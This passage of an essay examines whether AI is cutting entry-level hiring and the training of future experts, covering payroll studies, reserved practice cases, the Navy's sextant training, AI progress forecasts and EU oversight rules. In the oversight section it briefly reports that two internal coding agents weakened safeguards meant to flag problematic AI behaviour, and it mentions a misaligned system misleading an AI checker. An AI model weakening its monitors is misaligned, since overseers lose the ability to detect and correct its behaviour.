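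The number of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. About half of the gap reflects growth elsewhere, so the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by much less than 19 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which is consistent with a hiring freeze.

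Over-hiring during the pandemic does not fully explain the gap. Firms may have hired too many people when borrowing was cheap and stopped when interest rates rose, which would have hit software companies especially hard. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall took them below it.

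Most of the decline in employment came in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This difference is easier to explain by AI than by interest rates.

The evidence that AI caused the gap is still incomplete. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some differences in trend also began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they do the analysis. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

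Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not, using résumés from 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. Ide reports that junior employment at the adopters fell 9 percent relative to the others, while senior employment was unaffected. Comparing firms comes closer to testing AI's effect than comparing occupations does. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

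Other researchers have found little or no harm. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely and changed how people divide up their work but had little measurable effect on earnings. Friebel and colleagues note that early-career employment did fall there, but that the firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff. Johnston and Makridis found gains in employment and wages for younger US workers, though Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen think the data may have been too coarse to show losses in particular groups. A study in Brazil found that AI displaced young workers from administrative jobs but helped those in production.

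A November 2026 report on white-collar workers of all ages estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by about two dozen companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people whom employers never hired, and names AI as a possible cause.

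The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. It also doesn't show how many of the missing workers would have been beginners. But slow hiring usually hurts beginners most, because they don't already have jobs.

Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that US employers have been hiring fewer beginners in occupations highly exposed to AI. AI probably caused some of this decline, but nobody can yet say how much.

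### What employers plan

Employers' stated plans are mixed. Roy's *66% of CEOs are freezing hiring while betting billions on AI*, a March 2026 commentary in *Fortune*, reported that two-thirds of chief executives were freezing hiring. *The seed-corn problem* cites a May 2026 survey by the Oliver Wyman Forum, in which 41 percent of finance chiefs expected their workforce to shift towards mid-level roles, 23 percent towards senior roles and only 13 percent towards junior roles.

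But the US National Association of Colleges and Employers projected in spring 2026 that hiring of that year's graduates would rise by about 5.6 percent, according to Rework's *AI Is Breaking the Entry-Level Job* (2026). The news site Forkast reports that Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced layoffs and hiring, said hiring was up 25 percent on the year before. Forkast also cites a Stanford brief from July 2026 in which only about 5 percent of firms reported that AI had measurably affected employment.

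These figures may all be right. Total graduate hiring can rise while hiring in exposed occupations falls, as the payroll data suggest. A manager may also hire one fewer junior without attributing it to AI. But finance chiefs' expectations are only a rough guide to how many people their companies will hire.

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG, which Afrouzi and colleagues cite, 53 percent of business leaders named slower development of junior staff as a concern. But even companies that share this concern may train too few people if rivals can hire away the experts they train.

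### Whether those hired still learn

None of these data measure learning. Payroll records count a junior who analyses contracts with a partner the same way as one who spends the day pasting in AI output. The second junior may never learn to handle an exception, but employment figures would not show this.

A smaller intake could also produce as many experts as before. If half of all beginners used to become experts and the intake fell by 19 percent, the supply of experts would stay the same as long as 62 percent of beginners now became experts. Better teaching or good AI tutors might raise the share that much. Firms may also need fewer experts if AI makes each of them more productive, so the size of the intake is not enough to predict a shortage.

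The data don't follow beginners to their next job either. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. If the mentors at these firms are less skilled, this is the movement Ide's model predicts. But a small firm may also give beginners more varied work and more time with its senior staff. To find out how well these beginners are trained, researchers would need to record each beginner's supervisor and work, then test several years later whether the beginner can handle difficult cases without AI.

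## Reserving real cases for learners

Without waiting for such tests, employers can keep some real work away from AI, or at least hide the AI's answers for a while, so that beginners learn by doing it. Bainbridge suggested this kind of practice for plant operators, and the FAA advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on normal flights. Most of the recent proposals for AI come from medicine.

The simplest way to reserve cases for learners is to switch the AI off. In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov proposed regular AI-off sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of their competence. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who perform lung procedures. They found that 84 percent wanted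 AI-free training sessions, and 70 percent supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. Most of the specialists work where AI is still rare in their field, so their answers reflect a fear of deskilling rather than experience of it.

Licensing bodies could also require a minimum number of unaided cases. Surgical residents already have to complete minimum numbers of operations, but a rule about AI would have to specify whether the AI was on as well as how much the trainee did. Nobody has good evidence for choosing the number. In December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European endoscopy society's position in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. They want anyone who uses AI to have basic competence in endoscopy, but they set no quota. They also make no recommendation on whether trainees should learn the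 basics before they start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

Another option is to leave the AI on but withhold its answer until the learner has committed to their own, as Wu proposed for radiology. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested having younger doctors redo work the AI has already done. With both approaches, the patient still benefits from the AI.

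### How much work learners would need

The share of cases an organisation has to reserve is the number of learners who qualify each year, times the cases each one needs, divided by the yearly caseload. Suppose a radiology department reads 200,000 scans a year and five radiologists qualify there annually. If each needs 10,000 unaided cases, the department must reserve 50,000 scans a year, or 25 percent of its work. If each needs 2,000, it must reserve 5 percent. The length of training doesn't change the share, because a longer programme has more learners at any time, each doing fewer cases a year.

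Smaller organisations have a harder time reserving enough cases. A department with 40,000 scans a year could not give five learners 10,000 each even if it reserved every scan.

Choosing instructive cases can greatly reduce the number of cases each learner needs. Suppose one case in 20 is instructive and a learner needs 500 of those. If learners take cases as they come, each needs 10,000. If someone picks out the 500 and adds 1,500 ordinary cases, so that the learner still learns what normal cases look like, 2,000 are enough.

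However, the five learners handle the same 2,500 instructive cases either way, out of only 10,000 the department gets each year, so a quarter of the patients with an instructive scan would still have a learner read it. Selection therefore saves labour but doesn't spare the patients for whom a learner's mistake is probably most likely. It also requires recognising an instructive case before anyone has worked on it, and an AI that can flag the cases it is unsure about will still miss the ones it gets confidently wrong.

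The extra working time depends on how much faster people are with AI. If a scan takes ten minutes unaided and two with AI, reserving 50,000 scans a year adds about 6,700 hours, the work of four full-time radiologists. Reserving 10,000 adds about 1,300 hours, less than one radiologist's work. Learners can also share scans, which surgeons can't do with operations. If all five learners read the same 10,000 scans before anyone sees the AI's answer, the department reserves only 5 percent of its scans, though the learners spend as many hours as they would on separate ones.

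### Routine cases or the cases AI can't do

People who want to reserve work for learners disagree about which work to reserve. Marchi and Corbetta worry that AI will take away the basic cases on which trainees build their skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, similarly argues that trainees who have only measured anatomy with AI may not be able to tell when the AI is wrong. This concern fits the case of the fire officer, whose sixth sense came from years of ordinary fires.

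Catrinescu (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October. In the model, AI covers some of a firm's tasks well enough that the user's skill matters little. Juniors do these tasks and seniors do the rest. Catrinescu assumes that practice on covered tasks only makes juniors fluent in what the AI already provides, so they can become seniors only by practising, without AI, on tasks it does not cover.

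The model tracks this with a pipeline index, which is the product of three numbers:

- the number of juniors, relative to 2022
- the share of their work that juniors do without AI
- the share of the firm's work that AI does not cover, relative to 2022

An index of 1 means the firm produces new seniors as fast as it did before AI. In the main scenario for 2035, the firm has 96 percent as many juniors as in 2022, and they do 43 percent of their work unaided. The uncovered share has fallen from 50 to 43 percent of all work, or to 87 percent of its old level. The index is therefore 0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87, or about 0.36. The firm has been short of seniors since 2032.

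Catrinescu proposes having juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work without AI. This raises the index to 0.59. That is enough to keep the number of seniors within 2 percent of what the firm needs until 2050, because AI and the juniors have taken over some of the seniors' work. The work reserved for juniors is about 9 percent of the firm's total. Juniors do it at roughly half the quality of a senior, so the firm loses about 4 percent of its output each year. Catrinescu expects managers to refuse, because they would see that loss immediately and the shortage of seniors only years later.

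The result depends much more on how often juniors use AI than on how much work AI covers. If juniors did everything unaided in 2035, the index would be 0.98, even with AI covering just as many tasks. This is a problem for Catrinescu's argument, because their unaided work would be routine. The formula multiplies all the juniors' unaided practice by the uncovered share, but it doesn't require any of that practice to be on uncovered work. Taken strictly, the assumption would mean that the firm produced no seniors in 2022 either, when its juniors did only routine tasks. The model's results therefore give some support to reserving routine cases for learners.

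The inputs are also uncertain. Catrinescu calls the central assumption the least tested part of the paper, and chose many of the other values without data. In the main scenario, AI covers only 57 percent of the firm's work by 2035, which already looks too low for programming. With settings meant to represent more powerful AI agents, juniors hand over all their work and the index falls to zero. Giving them a fifth of the work AI doesn't cover raises it only to 0.31.

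The index also leaves out anything juniors learn while using AI. A junior who has to deal with the AI's mistakes may learn where it tends to fail, which is much of what an exception handler needs to know. Catrinescu accepts that whether juniors learn this way is an open question. The model also can't represent a junior who attempts a task alone and then delivers the AI's version. Catrinescu says this would avoid part of the loss in quality, though it would help less on work where nobody can rely on the AI's answer.

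Learners probably need both routine cases and cases that AI can't handle. Routine cases help them notice exceptions the AI has missed, while the others teach them how to proceed once they know something is wrong. A handler who only receives cases the AI has flagged might need fewer routine ones. Researchers could settle this by training similar beginners on different mixtures and then testing them all on exceptions, but nobody seems to have done so.

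### Practising on real clients

A patient who comes for an examination wants the best one available, but may get a worse one so that a trainee can learn. Teaching hospitals have always had residents examine and operate on patients under supervision, because this trains the next doctors. The hospital also needs the residents' labour, so a patient who refused to see one might have to wait longer. AI weakens this justification, because a hospital that reserves a case for a learner is deliberately withholding a better service it could provide immediately and at little cost.

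How much patients lose from AI-free sessions varies by procedure. If the results of the Swedish mammography trial held elsewhere, switching the AI off would mean missing about seven more cancers in every hundred. The case against AI-free sessions is weaker in colonoscopy. A US guideline made no recommendation on using AI there because the evidence on cancers and deaths was so uncertain, according to an article from the American College of Gastroenterology (2025).

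According to the limbic's *First global consensus sets rules for AI in endoscopy*, an international panel warned that a guideline's endorsement of an AI system can change the legal standard of care. A hospital that missed a cancer while the system was switched off for training might then have to justify that decision in court.

Checking the learner's work afterwards avoids most of the harm when the result can wait. A trainee can read a scan and record an answer, the AI can read it next, and a senior can settle any disagreement before the patient hears the result, with only a small delay. The same method works for a contract. In a colonoscopy, someone would have to inspect the bowel again while the patient is still on the table, and in surgery the check may come too late. An AI check is also of little use on the work Catrinescu wants to give to juniors, because the AI can't do that work reliably,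 so the client depends on a human supervisor.

Hospitals should ask patients for consent, but consent doesn't settle who should take the risk. If patients can choose the AI, many will, and learners may be left with people who didn't understand the question or felt unable to refuse. Choosing patients at random would be fairer. Anyone treated by an experienced doctor benefits from the earlier patients that doctor learned on, so it seems reasonable to ask everyone to accept a small chance of being a learner's case, provided the added risk is small and a supervisor is present. This argument is less convincing for a company that hires a law firm, but the firm can offer a lower fee instead.

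### Residencies outside medicine

Molly Kinder proposes in *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* (Brookings, January 2026) that other professions train people as hospitals do. Medical residents make real decisions from the start, while senior doctors explain their reasoning and gradually give them more freedom. Under Kinder's plan, junior lawyers would watch negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and slowly take over cases, instead of spending years reviewing documents. Junior consultants would attend client presentations from their first day.

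Kinder, like Catrinescu, would therefore give beginners mostly work that AI can't do. But medical residents also see many ordinary patients. According to Medical Economics (2026), residency turns knowledge into judgement partly through repeated cases. A lawyer who skipped document work would get less of that repetition.

The plan also needs money. US taxpayers support medical residencies mainly through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Medicare pays hospitals part of the cost of employing and teaching residents, and pays teaching hospitals extra for treating Medicare patients. In 1997 Congress limited the number of residents each existing teaching hospital could claim for, and stagnant funding is one reason for the shortage of radiologists. Public money can keep training going when hospitals would not pay for it, but limits on that money can also hold down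 the number of places.

Kinder thinks companies that automate entry-level jobs, not taxpayers, should pay to train lawyers and consultants, by contributing to a shared fund for residencies. Kinder compares this to the British apprenticeship levy, which large employers pay on their payroll and can recover only by spending it on approved training. But it is hard to prove that a company automated a job it never advertised. A payroll levy is easier to collect, but it brings in less from companies that replace staff with AI, the ones Kinder most wants to charge.

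### The US Navy's return to the sextant

The US Navy has already tried to restore a skill that a machine had replaced. In celestial navigation, a sailor measures the height of the sun or a star above the horizon with a sextant and calculates the ship's position from that. This seemed unnecessary after GPS arrived. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, writes that the Navy's university training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006, though the Los Angeles Times (2015) dates the academy's decision to 1998. The Navy also removed it from ship inspections, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*.

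U.S. Navy ships' navigators began learning celestial navigation again in 2011, and Naval Academy students did in 2015, because satellites can fail and enemies can jam their signals. The academy's teaching amounted to three hours in one course.

Practice at sea was slower to return. Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to do a set of celestial calculations each day. O'Donnell, who teaches navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done this exercise (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025, *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*). Fewer than half had. Most admitted that it was the first thing they gave up when they had too much administrative work.

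In 2022 Chlaupek, then the navigator of the USS Essex, took the ship from Hawaii to California without letting the bridge crew use GPS. The crew had prepared on two earlier ocean crossings by plotting positions by hand and comparing them with the electronic ones. During the voyage, a team elsewhere on the ship still had GPS and would alert Chlaupek if the ship strayed more than 10 nautical miles from its route. On the first day it was 5 miles off, within that limit, so the crew had to find and correct the error themselves. They stayed within 2 miles for the rest of the 1,800-mile trip. This is a good model for reserved practice because GPS served as a check on the crew's work without giving them the answer. But it took a lot of expert time, since Chlaupek and O'Donnell each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge.

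By 2026 the Navy had ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. It had also lengthened the navigators' course from five weeks to seven, and pass rates among enlisted sailors had risen by 17 percent. O'Donnell, an instructor, says that students who start with paper charts can later notice when an electronic display seems wrong. That is O'Donnell's impression, and the Navy does not appear to have published any test of how well ordinary crews navigate when GPS fails.

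The Navy could also draw on people who had never lost the skill. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* describes how an out-of-practice officer on the USS Benfold had four students from the US Merchant Marine Academy work with the crew on a voyage from Japan to Guam. These students still had to master the sextant, partly because the Coast Guard's licensing exam for ship's officers emphasizes it heavily, according to Ocean Navigator. Commercial ships also have GPS, so employers alone might not have preserved the skill.

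### Who would enforce it

The Navy can give orders and has no commercial rivals, but its crews still often skipped the daily exercise. Other organisations should expect at least as much trouble. In each proposal, someone has a reason to avoid the practice:

| Proposal | Who could enforce it | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free sessions | The employer, or the body that accredits its training | Cancel them when work piles up |
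| Minimum number of unaided cases | The licensing body | Count cases in which the trainee did little |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | The employer, through its software | Enter a guess, or ask another AI |
| Giving juniors work that AI can't do | The employer | Give it to seniors, who do it better |
| Residencies paid for by a levy | The government | Relabel ordinary work as training |

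Competition gives employers another reason not to reserve cases for learners. A rival that reserves none has lower costs, so it can both charge less and hire away the people others have trained, as in Becker's problem.

A licensing rule removes the advantage of not training because it applies to every firm, but programmers and consultants usually don't need a licence. Members of a licensed profession may also support a high training minimum because it limits the number of newcomers. A levy can cover unlicensed work, and it takes away most of what a firm saves by not training. A tax on automation could also cover unlicensed work, but neither the levy nor the tax ensures that juniors learn anything.

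For licensed occupations, testing people may work better than counting the cases they have handled. A licensing exam could require candidates to handle unfamiliar cases without AI and to find the mistakes in an AI's work. Employers whose juniors kept failing would then have a reason to give them practice, and each employer could look for the cheapest mix of real cases and simulation that gets people through. The exam would need new cases every year, or juniors could pass by studying old ones without learning the job.

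## Whether people will still be needed for the exceptions

An exam in finding an AI's mistakes would be pointless if another AI could find them more reliably than any candidate. Training a radiologist or a senior lawyer takes about a decade, so someone who starts in 2027 will qualify around 2037. If AI can handle today's exceptions by then, the new expert will have prepared for a job that has disappeared, and employers will have gained nothing by reserving real cases for learners.

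### The case for stopping now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) by autumn 2028, and half of those that take ten working years by autumn 2029. A beginner who started in 2027 would then have more than seven years of training left.

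Errors in the measurement barely affect this conclusion. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace models improve that much in about four months.

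*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. "Replace" here means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

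Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

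Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early, but the AI Futures Project recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Less than three months before its update, even its most aggressive model put the chance of an AI-driven speedup this large by November 2026 below 4 percent. If its new forecast is right, Catrinescu's main scenario for 2035 is far too cautious about AI.

AI could also make successors unnecessary without being perfect. Once it handles most exceptions better than the people who would otherwise receive them, passing a hard case to a person will usually make the outcome worse. Those people will often be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. Microsoft already reports that its diagnostic system outperforms doctors on difficult cases, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

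### Uneven progress

Forecasts based on benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. In October 2026, they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

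Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times what Google's managed. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the benchmark's rate of progress. The gap would protect a beginner's future job only if AI also improved much more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

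The evidence on that question is mixed. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the agents succeeded more often in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could complete at those success rates, which were below 80 percent, more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. Agents' ability to succeed sometimes may be improving faster than their ability to succeed reliably. For exceptions, reliability matters more than occasional success, unless someone can quickly tell which answers are wrong.

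Task length is also a poor measure of how difficult an exception is. A person needs a second or two to see whether a school bus has its signals on. The question in Austin was an exception because the car couldn't answer it with confidence, and a trend in the length of software tasks doesn't show how soon cars will be able to.

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when nobody knows the answer or it takes years to emerge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so,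 METR rated the newest models' work as borderline above its standard, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

This is a weaker reason to train people than it seems, because people also need feedback to become skilled, as Kahneman and Klein stressed. If nobody can tell afterwards whether a decision was right, the person making it may contribute authority more than expertise. For example, a client deciding whether to settle a lawsuit has to choose how much risk to accept, which can't be determined by legal training.

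### What people could add to a better AI

Even if AI outperformed experts on nearly every case, there would still be reasons to keep them, one of which is that the AI may be unavailable. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that organisations often discover the value of human skill only when something breaks, and that firms can keep up their output while losing the ability to recover. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but a rough calculation suggests how many people an outage would require.

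A hospital that reads 200,000 scans a year handles about 550 a day. If a fifth of them are urgent and each takes ten minutes to read without AI, an outage would leave people with about 18 hours of urgent reading a day. Three radiologists could do that, whereas reading every scan without AI would take a staff of about 20. The three would need to be fast at ordinary scans as well as hard ones, because during an outage every urgent scan becomes an exception that a person has to read. A second AI from another company could cover many outages, but not a failure of the hospital's own network.

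Copies of one AI system also share the same errors. If two independent readers each miss 5 percent of cancers, both will miss only 1 cancer in 400. Two identical copies of an AI that misses 5 percent would both miss 1 in 20. Systems from different developers would probably fall in between, since they learn from much of the same data. A human reader helps most if they learned to read scans independently, because people taught with the same AI may share errors too, as He and colleagues found.

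Finally, someone has to judge whether the AI is doing what people want. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but describes it as working under human supervision. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to release a system. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace researchers soon, but they think companies are not on track to make such systems trustworthy, and they want development to pause or slow down. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal could also mislead an AI that checks its work.

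Human experts may not be able to supervise a system that is much better than they are. If an AI reads scans far more accurately than any radiologist, the radiologist will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Hospitals could still compare the AI's readings with later biopsies and look for patterns in its errors. This would require people who understand both medicine and statistics, but probably far fewer of them than the radiologists who read scans today.

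### An expert or a signature

A hospital may also need a person to take responsibility for a decision, but that person can sign off on it without understanding the case. Merely approving the AI's answers gives an injured patient someone to sue but doesn't improve the answers.

| Reason to keep a person | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| AI performs unevenly | Expertise in the tasks where AI is weak |
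| Nobody can check the answer | Expertise if experience is known to help, otherwise authority to decide |
| Outages | Expertise in urgent cases, including ordinary ones |
| Copies of an AI share errors | Expertise learned independently of that AI |
| Someone must judge the AI's work | Expertise, including in testing AI |
| Someone must be responsible | A signature, unless the law also requires competence |

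The European Union's AI Act does require competent human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the rules reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions.

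As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of both: the listed uses include software that sorts job applications, and the AI built into products includes safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, with only one having appeared by October.

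Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the delay did not change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators only bought themselves time. The law may therefore not protect a beginner's job for 30 years. If AI became clearly safer without human intervention, legislators would face pressure to drop the requirement.

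The Act also does not specify how much training makes an overseer competent. A company might try to comply with a short course on its software that teaches people how to stop the system but not how to recognize when they should. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that overseers need enough knowledge to notice when something is wrong. A licensing exam on an AI's mistakes would set a clearer standard.

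### How long today's experts will last

Suppose that 3 percent of an occupation's experts leave each year and nobody replaces them. After ten years, 74 percent remain. If employers notice the shortage then and start training beginners, who need ten years to become experts, the number of experts will keep falling until year 20, when 54 percent remain.

The real decline would probably speed up, because a workforce with no new members gets older. If careers last about 33 years and experts' ages are evenly spread, 70 percent remain after ten years but only 40 percent after 20. Many of those still working may also have lost some skill if AI has been doing most of the work.

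Recovery would also be slow. From 54 percent, closing half the gap would take about 23 years with recruitment at the old rate. Doubling the intake would restore the original number in about 12 years, provided the remaining experts had time to teach so many beginners.

Employers who stop taking beginners but let their current trainees finish would see no shortage at first, because people would keep qualifying for another ten years. This delay hides the problem, but it also means that a short pause would do fairly little harm. An occupation that took no beginners for three years would be short of about 9 percent of its experts by around 2040. By the end of the pause, employers would know whether the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 had come true. A ten-year pause would be much more dangerous, because teachers would retire and programmes would close.

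### Training as insurance

Nobody has to be sure that experts will be needed in order to justify training some. Let *C* be the cost of training one expert, minus the value of the work they do while learning. Let *L* be the loss if that expert is missing when needed, and *p* the probability that experts will still be needed. Training is worthwhile if

*pL* > *C*

The first few experts would prevent the largest losses, because they would handle the most urgent cases. Suppose an invented occupation has 100 experts, each of whom costs $1 million to train. If experts are still needed, the first 20 each prevent $20 million in losses by covering emergencies. The next 30 each prevent $4 million by resolving hard cases that can wait, and the last 50 each prevent $1.5 million.

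| Probability that experts are needed | Number worth training | Training cost | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | 20 | $20 million | $40 million |
| 40% | 50 | $50 million | $208 million |
| 80% | 100 | $100 million | $476 million |

With these numbers, someone who doubts that experts will be needed should train far fewer of them, but should stop altogether only if the probability of needing them is below 5 percent. That probability must include cases where AI can do the work but people are still needed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI will be able to do all the work by 2037, and a 10 percent chance that, if it can, society will still need experts for outages, shared errors or supervision. The probability of needing experts is then the 10 percent chance that AI can't do all the work plus 9 percent, or 19 percent, which justifies training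 the first 20.

The 20 experts would need regular practice to stay useful. If AI did all the ordinary work, someone would have to reserve cases for them, and *C* should include the cost of doing so. Faster training would make it safer to wait. If good simulators and AI tutors could train an expert in five years instead of ten, employers would need to predict only half as far ahead. Individual firms will still buy too little of this insurance, because much of the loss would fall on their clients and on other firms.

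### What a beginner risks

A country can train 20 people knowing that it may not need them, but each of those people has only one career. Suppose a beginner earns $30,000 a year less than in another job for ten years, then $60,000 a year more for 25 years if the role still exists. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the training costs $232,000 in today's money and the later gains are worth $519,000, so the training pays only if the role has at least a 45 percent chance of surviving. A beginner who thinks the chance is lower might sensibly refuse a place, even if society has good reason to offer it.

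The risk is much smaller if the beginner finds out early. If it becomes clear after two years whether the role will survive, a beginner who leaves then loses only $56,000, and the chance of survival needed to justify starting falls to 16 percent. Given the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, beginners could plausibly find out that early, though a technical breakthrough may not settle whether hospitals or courts will still want people. Beginners can also protect themselves by choosing training whose first years are useful elsewhere, such as general medicine before radiology.

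If beginners are unlikely to learn early on whether the role will survive, someone else has to share the risk. If the role has a 20 percent chance of surviving, the beginner in this example would need about $17,000 a year in extra pay during training to break even.
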